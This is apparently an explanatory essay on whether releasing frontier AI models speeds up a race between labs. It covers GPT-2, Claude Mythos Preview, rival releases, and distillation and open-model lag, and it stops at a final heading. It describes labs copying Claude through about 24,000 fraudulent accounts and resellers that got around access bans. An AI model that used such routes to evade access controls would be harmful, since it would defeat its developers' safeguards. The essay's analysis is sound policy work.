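# The acceleration argument against releasing frontier AI models

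## What does it mean to say that releasing a model starts a race?

The acceleration argument is a case against releasing powerful AI models that does not depend on the models being dangerous. People who make it say a release starts a race because they expect it to push rival companies and countries to build their own systems faster and with less care. They also doubt that anyone could slow those rivals down afterwards.

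Most of the competitors in the race are labs, the companies and institutes that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The best-known labs include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Governments also compete, especially those of the United States and China.

Labs are in a race when each moves faster, or takes less care, because it expects the others to get ahead. A lab that hurries only because customers will pay for a better model is not racing, since it would hurry just as much with no competitors. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 posts reported by Fortune (2026) that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors lead companies to keep building a technology that they believe could cause human extinction. Acting on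 that fear is racing in the strict sense, but responding to commercial pressure is racing only to the extent that the pressure comes from rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the industry, applies the same idea by comparing how fast competing labs develop AI with how fast they would do so under a common rule.

OpenAI named this worry "acceleration risk" when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The term referred to the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines, each of which OpenAI said makes AI more dangerous to society. OpenAI also recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect that risk.

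Standards fall when a lab skips or shortens tests that it would otherwise have run. The spread of bad norms is slower and harder to see. Once several labs have launched without, say, an outside evaluation, doing so becomes normal and newcomers copy it. Shorter timelines mean that more capable AI arrives earlier. That would do damage even if every lab kept its standards, because safety researchers and lawmakers would have fewer months to prepare. Timelines can shorten without standards falling, since a lab that doubles its staff may build sooner and test just as thoroughly.

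### Forms of release and the public frontier

Releasing a model means making it usable outside the lab. A lab can put the model into a product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022, or sell access through a programming interface, so that other companies can build on the model without holding a copy. It can also limit access to selected partners, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download the model and run it.

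These forms of release differ in who gets the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper on release decisions, compares a public release, which gives the newest model to both defenders and attackers, with a "pre-release", which gives it only to defenders and leaves attackers one generation behind. The paper deals with attacks, but the distinction also matters for racing. A release to partners keeps the model away from most customers and from rival engineers, but it may not keep rivals from learning that such a model exists.

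A lab speeds up no rivals by not building a model, and hardly any by building one in complete secrecy. The effect is larger once competitors hear of the model, larger again if the lab demonstrates it publicly, and largest after public release, when customers can use it and start asking other companies for one. Information can also speed up rivals without a release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluator's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors, so the redactions are only weak evidence of how large it thinks the effect is.

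The public frontier is the capability of the best model that outsiders can use. It is usually behind the best model that exists, because labs use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart in METR's assessment to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The estimate counts each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so it leaves out whatever a smaller group had before then.

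The gap may grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that a public launch takes a great deal of work on safeguards, interfaces, legal questions and cloud partners, which distracts a lab that wants to use its models to build better ones.

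A lab that holds a model back therefore leaves the public frontier where it was, but it may still be racing, and it may even give its rivals a reason to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to develop more slowly than they could. Rivals in the model can observe a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Anyone who opposes a launch because it could encourage racing also has to consider that secrecy could do the same.

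### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case against a given launch rests on five claims:

1. The launch changes what rivals do.
2. The change makes them faster or less careful.
3. Rivals would not have made the same change soon anyway.
4. Nobody can undo the change.
5. Its cost is greater than the benefits of releasing the model.

If all five hold, the lab should keep the model back, or at least wait. They call for quite different evidence.

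Launch dates are limited evidence of whether rivals respond to a release. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined a sample of 30 frontier versions. Eight came from Anthropic, the leading developer in the sample, and the median one of those eight arrived a week after a rival's frontier release. Training a frontier model takes longer than a week, so the rival's launch could at most have changed when Anthropic released a model it already had. Chance could also account for much of the pattern. The leading developers in the data release about six times a year, so three rivals would together launch something about every three weeks, and gaps of a week or two would occur even if no lab paid attention to the others. Records from inside the labs would be better evidence, such as a memo that moves a deadline or a budget that managers approved in the week after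 a launch and had refused the month before.

A rival can also respond without racing, by cutting its prices, copying a feature or waiting. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how the harmful response comes about. One company shortens its safety testing to launch sooner, expecting to gain ground, and the others do the same to protect their positions. Their relative positions end up roughly unchanged, and all of them have done less testing than they wanted. Grey and Segerie add that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, labs feel pressure to answer with releases of their own and often cut planned evaluations short. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but finding out how often it happens would require knowing how many weeks of testing each model received before and after a rival's launch, and whether labs moved people and computing power from safety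 work to capabilities research.

Rivals might even respond by behaving better. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a lab can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices. In his example, new employees tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and it concerns how a lab behaves rather than the launch of a model. Still, it means that a change in rivals' conduct is not necessarily bad.

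Whether rivals would have done the same thing anyway is the hardest question to settle, because nobody can observe the world in which the launch did not happen. The best available evidence is what rivals already had. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic had finished training a chatbot by the summer of 2022 and was holding it back when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so at least one other lab could have launched something similar that year. How soon rivals would have acted also matters. If they would have made the same move two months later, the world lost about two months because of the launch, far less than if they would have waited three years. The launch's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it, and the acceleration argument is weak if that effect is small.

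After a release, both access to the model and the pace of the race can be hard to reverse. A lab can switch off a product, and Brinton mentions a period in 2026 when Anthropic's model Fable was rolled back. But a lab cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model does not make rivals forget what they have learned is possible. The starting-gun image may mislead about pace. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought in August that the race looked more like a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler admitted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. The following month six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but in the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that accord will not slow the race,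 because each lab stays free to choose how much of its effort goes into research. A case in which labs sped up after a launch and later slowed down again, by agreement or under a rule, would count against the claim that the change in pace is irreversible.

A milder form of the argument could still hold in such a case. If a launch speeds everyone up for a year and the effect then fades, the world has still lost some time for preparation, unless a later slowdown makes up for it. So a launch could do harm even if the acceleration were reversible, though irreversibility makes the harm larger and more frightening.

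Someone might accept all of this and still release the model, because users benefit, the lab earns money and learns how the model behaves when others use it, and the public finds out what AI can do. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Such gains are hard to compare with a few lost months, and reasonable people will disagree about which matters more. Patel disputes that releasing models worsens the race at all. He thinks a rule forcing labs to release their models publicly before using them to build successors would reduce race dynamics.

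### A strong version and a weak version

Saying that a launch started a race can mean that developers began racing only after it, which is the strong version of the argument. In the weak version, they were already racing, and the launch made them go faster or take less care.

Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* is an example of the strong version, claiming that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race" by releasing its chatbot. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports an interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic held back its own chatbot in 2022 out of worry that a release would "kick off an arms race".

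The strong version fits the history poorly. Talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China is much older than ChatGPT. The timeline in the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* opens in November 2017, with a speech in which Eric Schmidt, long the head of Google, predicted that China would be ahead by 2025. Such talk doesn't show that a race was under way, and the institute complains that it has served to fend off regulation of large technology companies. OpenAI's motive for launching ChatGPT is stronger evidence. According to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a news story from early 2023, the company released it mainly to avoid being upstaged. A lab that launches because it fears others will get there first is already racing. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*, published around the same time, described ChatGPT as "not the only game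 in town" and pointed to a similar model from Google that made music.

The strong version might be true if it is read more narrowly. ChatGPT drew a million users in five days and may well have started a race to sell chatbots within a longer-running race to build capable models. Anyone who says that a launch started a race should therefore specify which race they mean.

The weak version can be true even if the race would have happened without the release. OpenAI was not alone in pursuing language models, according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, but ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", and Google launched its chatbot Bard within four months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rival labs would reach some dangerous level of capability in thirty months without a certain launch and in twenty-four months with it. The labs are racing either way, but the launch leaves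 everyone who was trying to prepare with six months less. The Bard example supports a more modest claim, since a company can release a chatbot early without building its next model any earlier.

For a lab deciding whether to launch a model at the end of 2026, only the weak version of the claim is of much use. A race is clearly under way already. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for labs to improve their models more slowly. A new launch can't start that race, but it might speed it up, however many launches came before it. Amodei grants something close to this in his November essay, where he writes that a leading lab can do more to improve safety at other labs, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

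The weak version is easier to believe, but it gives a lab less reason to hold back. If a release would start a race that might otherwise never happen, that is a weighty reason against it. If it would only speed up an existing race, the lab needs to know by how much. A model slightly worse than the best one already on sale does not advance the public frontier and probably speeds up the race very little, while a model far ahead of anything outsiders have used could speed it up a great deal.

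## How does this differ from the fear that the model itself will be misused?

The more familiar reason for withholding a model is that people might misuse it to cause harm. For example, a criminal might get a chatbot to write software for breaking into a hospital's computers. The acceleration argument is about people at rival labs, who may never use the model and mostly mean no harm.

| | Misuse | Acceleration |
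|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm? | People who use the model | Rival developers, whether or not they use it |
| Does it depend on what the model can do? | Yes, the model must help with something harmful | Yes, but the model need only impress rivals or win their customers |
| Do safeguards and vetted access help? | Often a great deal | Usually very little |
| Does withdrawing the model end it? | For that model, yes, unless people have downloaded the weights | No, because rivals have already learned what is possible |
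| Can an announcement alone cause it? | Rarely | Yes, if rivals believe it |

The concern about misuse depends on how much a model's capabilities add to the harm people could already do with other tools, while the concern about acceleration depends on how far those capabilities exceed what rivals expected. A model that was exceptionally good at teaching children arithmetic, for example, could alarm every competitor even if it were of no use to a criminal.

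Safeguards separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and vetting screens the people who make them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5. The default version refuses to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A version for vetted defenders will write the exploit but won't try it on a live system. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will also try it on a live system for authorised testers. These levels do a lot to keep attack tools from criminals, but they don't reduce the pressure on a competitor that is losing customers to a better model.

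Good safeguards can even make acceleration worse, because they let a lab give everyone a model it would otherwise have restricted to a few users. Anthropic, for example, sells its most capable models in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company gives the Mythos form only to vetted organisations, and developed the Fable form, which blocks or limits risky work, so that it could offer similar capabilities more broadly.

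Rivals can act on an announcement straight away, even though nobody can use it directly to break into a computer. Attackers might still learn from a detailed one where to look.

### Four cases

Suppose a lab builds a model that translates novels far better than any other and is useless for crime. Someone worried about misuse would release it, while someone worried about acceleration would want the lab to wait, or at least launch it quietly. The acceleration argument has to justify holding back by itself only in a case like this, which makes the case a good test of whether a person accepts the argument.

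Suppose a small research group trains a specialised model that helps people design toxins, and the big labs ignore it. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep the weights private and vet users. The acceleration concern gives no reason to restrict the model, because nobody will develop AI faster in response.

If a model is neither dangerous nor startling, like a routine update, both concerns are content with a release.

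The hardest case is a model that is both dangerous and startling. Both concerns are then reasons to limit access, but they call for different amounts of publicity. To prevent misuse, a lab should tell defenders what the model can do so that they can prepare, and probably tell governments and the public as well. To avoid speeding up rivals, it should say as little as possible. The two concerns also lead to different decisions about when to open access. A lab worried about misuse can do so once its safeguards are good enough, while one worried about acceleration has to wait until rivals have something similar and the launch would no longer spur them on. A lab that announces a dangerous model but gives it only to selected defenders has done what preventing misuse requires, but the announcement may still speed up rivals.

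### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version of it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a blog post making the case for releasing the full model, quotes OpenAI's worry that people would use such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November (Synced, 2019). OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps gave it time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

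OpenAI reported that by August several organisations had developed systems that could train a model as large as the one it was withholding, and that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. But nobody had yet publicly released an equivalent of the full model, and some other developers had copied OpenAI's staged approach.

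So the delay kept the full model from most people for nine months, which is roughly what a lab worried about misuse would want. It may not have prevented much harm. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and accepted that motivated groups could replicate such models without a release. The delay would have failed as a way to stop rivals from building their own models, but OpenAI hadn't presented it as a way to do that. It is also unclear how many of those groups started work because of the announcement.

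### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave a similar reason when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, often with no human help. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic decided against a general release "largely due to these capabilities", according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model. According to a footnote, the company's safety policy did not require that decision.

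Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to fix as much software as they could first. It did not give racing between labs as a reason for limiting access. In the same launch post, it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", which suggests that it was not trying to calm a race.

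Eleven outside organisations joined the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) put the initial total at roughly 50 and said the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic still wanted to offer the same capabilities to everyone eventually, but said it knew of no developer with strong enough safeguards. To work towards them, it tested new safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7, which it released while admitting that the model was weaker than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*.

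Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was among the eleven launch partners, so it could use the model from the start, though only for cybersecurity work. If the purpose of vetting is to keep out hackers, there is no reason to exclude a rival lab.

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered its own restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It was a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests, and OpenAI limited it at first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows new models, called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI did not mention Anthropic. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) presented the model as preparation for OpenAI's more capable systems and as part of an access programme that had started in February. Adjusting an existing model takes much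 less time than training a new one, so OpenAI could have brought the launch forward after hearing about Mythos, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos in three of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs are too few to rank the two models, but no model before Mythos had finished the attack, so OpenAI was clearly close. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities.

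OpenAI almost certainly did not catch up because of the announcement, since sixteen days is too short to build a frontier model. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) mentions that some Nvidia employees had tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks, so it probably existed by the time Anthropic announced Mythos. The release came so soon afterward mostly because the two labs had reached a similar point at about the same time. Withholding Mythos also did not keep the public frontier where it was, because anyone could now use GPT-5.5, with safeguards on its riskier abilities.

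In June the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. While Anthropic was still dealing with the export controls, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Mythos 5. Withdrawing Anthropic's model therefore didn't stop the competition or remove the capability, since defenders and any attackers who got past OpenAI's vetting still had an equivalent tool.

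A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, came close in the same month. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that its new open-source model, GLM-5.2, could match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks by itself. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reported that security researchers found the model matched the latest American ones at finding security bugs but was behind on other tasks. If the researchers are right, the restrictions on Mythos gave defenders a head start of about two and a half months in bug-finding before a comparable open model arrived. That is well short of the six months at the low end of Anthropic's estimate, although finding bugs is only part of what made Mythos dangerous.

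### Can a model held back over misuse still set off a response?

How quickly rivals matched Mythos doesn't settle whether the announcement made them speed up, since they could have caught up without doing so. The best evidence that it influenced a rival comes from Google. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) describes an April town hall where Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, to move faster. Cai writes that this happened as Anthropic "raced ahead" with the Mythos preview. The account of the speech relies on one unnamed person, and Cai does not quote Brin naming Mythos as the reason.

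Brin also had other concerns. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported on 21 April that Google's leaders were worried about falling behind in coding tools, where Anthropic and others had more popular products. Businesses could already buy those products, but most couldn't get Mythos. So some of the pressure on Google, perhaps most of it, must have come from models its rivals had released.

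The push did not produce a quick launch. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes the model as Google's intended answer to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it had missed three deadlines and was still unreleased in August. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and seeing colleagues burn out. A lab can push its staff harder after a rival's announcement without finishing its next model any sooner.

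In China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, the restriction itself may have given companies a reason to build their own. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects Chinese reactions from the days after the announcement. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese security companies had no part in Project Glasswing and would have to develop the technology themselves. A popular technology account remarked that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is", which is almost all a rival needs to know to decide that it is behind.

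There were reports of a more concrete response in August. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was developing a model to rival Mythos. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing a Bloomberg story, reported that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon. ByteDance would presumably have built a stronger model anyway. The officials were preparing sanctions in case Washington acted first, which is different from speeding up AI development. The reports are good evidence that a model can alarm people who have no access to it, but much weaker evidence that their alarm led to any new model sooner.

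Keeping Mythos from the public also made it harder to copy. Labs that are behind can use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A Chinese article translated by ChinaTalk argues that if leading labs stop offering their best models, the labs behind them will be unable to distil those models and will struggle even to find out how they work. A restricted launch can therefore make rivals more eager to catch up while making it harder for them to do so. Which effect is larger probably depends on the rival. Google and OpenAI can train frontier models without copying anyone, so they lose little when a competitor withholds one, while a smaller lab that relies on distillation may lose a lot.

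### Where the two concerns overlap

The fear of misuse and the fear of acceleration are harder to separate when a model is good at AI research. Such a model can speed up a rival lab's work even if its release doesn't startle the lab, because the lab can use it to write training code, run experiments and build a better model of its own. The harm then comes through use, as it does with misuse, but the user may have no bad intentions and the result is faster AI development.

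Some measures that usually do little about acceleration become useful when outsiders use the model itself to develop AI. A lab can vet who gets access to the model or make it refuse certain work, as Anthropic did when it limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for people building AI. The lab can also withdraw the model, which would end the help, though outsiders would keep whatever they had already built with it.

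Mythos Preview also raised this problem. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic's employees had been using the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, while outside partners could use it only for cybersecurity. By limiting access because of the risk of misuse, Anthropic also kept a possible research tool from other labs while continuing to use it itself.

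Someone who worries only about misuse could be satisfied with that arrangement, but it gives less reassurance to someone who worries about racing, because the leading lab keeps a tool that could extend its lead, and its rivals have a reason to build their own. According to one of Cai's sources, Brin had been pushing Google to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, AI that can improve itself without human help.

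## By what steps could one company's launch speed up the others?

A launch might make rival labs develop their next models faster, or it might only make them release already-built models sooner than planned. These effects matter for different reasons, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose a rival finishes training a model in March and plans to test it until July. If it reacts to a competitor's launch by releasing in May, customers get the model two months earlier, but the rival's next model may arrive no sooner. If it reacts by doubling the computing power for its next model, it could reach a new level of capability months ahead of schedule. The acceleration argument is mainly about faster development. An early release supports the argument only if the rival skipped testing that mattered, or if the release speeds up another company's development.

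A launch could have these effects through six main channels. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Channel | What sets it off | Delay | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn that something is possible | A credible announcement | Weeks to change plans, months to train a model | Faster development |
| Investors learn that people will pay | A product with paying customers | A year or more | Faster development |
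| Rivals fear losing customers | A product, or an announced launch date | Days to weeks | Earlier release |
| Rivals copy the model | Any access they can get, including through resellers | Weeks to months | Faster development at labs that are behind |
| Outsiders use the model for AI research | General access or open weights | Weeks to months | Faster development |
| Governments see a national advantage | An announcement | Weeks for a statement, years for a budget | Depends on what they do |

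### Learning that something is possible

A lab that doesn't know which research idea will work usually spreads its staff and computing power over several. When a competitor demonstrates that one of them works, the lab can drop the others. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls these "four minute mile" effects, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after the first one did.

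One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months. They knew its general design but not the details, which DeepMind published the same day the team released its version. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original.

The other example is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Several labs had their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power. The technique was valuable: the best models have since gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test scores, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

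That gain came from the technique, though, and the launch of o1 contributed only if it led other labs to adopt reasoning sooner. The essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, the launch may have saved Anthropic little time because it had nearly developed them already, or a great deal because it needed only to know that the idea worked.

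This channel works only if rivals were in doubt and had the computing power to act once the doubt was gone. A launch can remove a lot of doubt if it shows that a new training method works, but hardly any if it shows only that a slightly bigger model is slightly better. Even a lab that understood the method at once would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Evidence of this effect inside a rival lab would be cancelled projects and a sudden shift of computing power to the idea that worked.

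### Money and customers

Until people pay for a technology, investors can only guess what it is worth. A successful product gives them revenue figures, which labs can use to raise money for chips and staff. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by August 2026 and attributed the growth to coding and similar tasks.

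For this to speed up AI, investors must have been unsure beforehand, and labs must be able to turn the money into computing power. Neither is as true as it was in 2022. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for running models was growing much faster than the computing capacity to meet it. Building more chip factories and data centres takes years. While chips are scarce, a lab that raises more money may outbid another lab for them, speeding up its own work but slowing the other lab's.

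The same newsletter reported that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, much as Epoch AI had projected. Because spending followed the forecast so closely, it is unlikely that any one recent launch caused a jump, although ChatGPT may have contributed to the whole trend. If a launch did have an effect, chip orders, funding rounds or hiring would rise well above what forecasters had expected just before it.

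A lab can react much faster to the fear of losing customers, but only if it has a nearly ready model and its customers can easily switch. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 twenty-three days later. The models scored 153.5 and 153.7 on Epoch AI's index, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Twenty-three days was too short for Google's launch to have changed more than OpenAI's release date and perhaps the last weeks of testing, as was also the case with GPT-5.5 after the Mythos announcement.

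Whether an earlier launch date does any harm depends on what the lab gave up to meet it. Outsiders might see signs of this, such as independent testers getting less time than the lab promised or the safety report coming out after the model. If the lab had already finished its tests and was only waiting for a convenient week, launching earlier doesn't make the release less safe. It can still affect other labs, which see what is possible sooner and can start copying it sooner.

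Experts take the danger seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6% if nobody took further precautions. But the definition of competitive dynamics covered both rapid development and rapid deployment, so the survey doesn't show which of the two worried them. It also measured what they expected rather than what labs had done.

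### Copying

To distil a released model, a lab sends it many questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as teachers and Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the student. At first the student solved fewer than 1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Training it on questions and final answers raised that to 3%, while training it on the teachers' worked solutions raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, the student reached 11% with final answers alone and between 12% and 16% with worked solutions. A much larger student model could probably learn more from the hard problems. Summaries of the teachers' reasoning also helped, though less than the full text,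 so showing users only a summary makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing this. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is unusually direct evidence of a rival reacting to a launch, though it comes from a company that competes with these labs and supports limits on chip exports to China. The labs got around Anthropic's ban on use in China through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

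How much time or money this saves is uncertain. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a lab reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. That limit matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A student model much smaller than its teacher loses some of the teacher's abilities, and distilled models tend to look better on popular tests than in ordinary use. Labs also need to let a reasoning model learn from its own trial and error, which takes computing power and engineering that they can't get by copying another model's answers. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also wrote that copiers could not reproduce the full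 capabilities of American models.

Distillation therefore helps a lab catch up with the best model it can access, but not overtake it. It speeds up the frontier only indirectly, if the leaders hurry because a competitor is close behind, or if a lab saves money by copying and then spends it on original research.

An announcement alone gives a copier nothing to train on, and access for a few vetted partners gives it very little. Open weights give it the most, because anyone who has them can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which is more informative than the chosen word alone, and the developer can't cut off their access.

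Labs also learn from published papers, gossip and one another's former employees. This would happen without any particular launch, although a successful launch may make a lab's staff more attractive to recruiters. Leading labs benefit too, since they read smaller labs' papers and hire their researchers.

Copying leaves better evidence than most of the other ways one company's launch could speed up the others. The copied lab can see thousands of near-identical prompts arriving from linked accounts. Outsiders can compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and some have inferred from this that DeepSeek stopped learning from OpenAI's models and started learning from Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust this method.

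If copying is important, blocking it should slow the copiers down. In November 2026 The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to block copying, together with American limits on the use of overseas data centres, were delaying GLM-5.5, the next model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Neither case isolates the effect of copying, because Zhipu faced both restrictions at once and Moonshot's estimate is about chips.

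### How quickly do others match a new capability?

Researchers often use open-weight models to measure how fast followers catch up, because anyone can test these models and the labs that publish them are mostly behind the frontier. They take an open model's score and find the date when a closed model first reached it. Estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings; the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests.

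| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months in October 2025, 4 months in May 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, 4 to 7 months in mid-2026 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Mixed capabilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

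The longer lag on private tests suggests that some developers have tuned their models to questions they could see in advance. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) points out that a single number can also hide differences between tasks, because a model may have caught up at some and not at others.

On short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged it "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Given these results, the restrictions on Mythos probably gave defenders a longer head start than reports implied in June, when security researchers described GLM-5.2 as a match for the latest American models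 at finding bugs.

These lags all measure how long followers took to catch up in the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the time a follower will need to reach today's best model, which could be longer or shorter. AISI similarly says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

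A short lag doesn't prove that launches speed followers up. Followers might stay four months behind because they copy each new model, or because they are making the same advances independently and started a little later. One way to tell would be to watch what happens when a leading lab keeps a model private. The followers' lag behind the best private model should grow if they depend on copying and stay about the same if they don't.

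### Using the model to build AI

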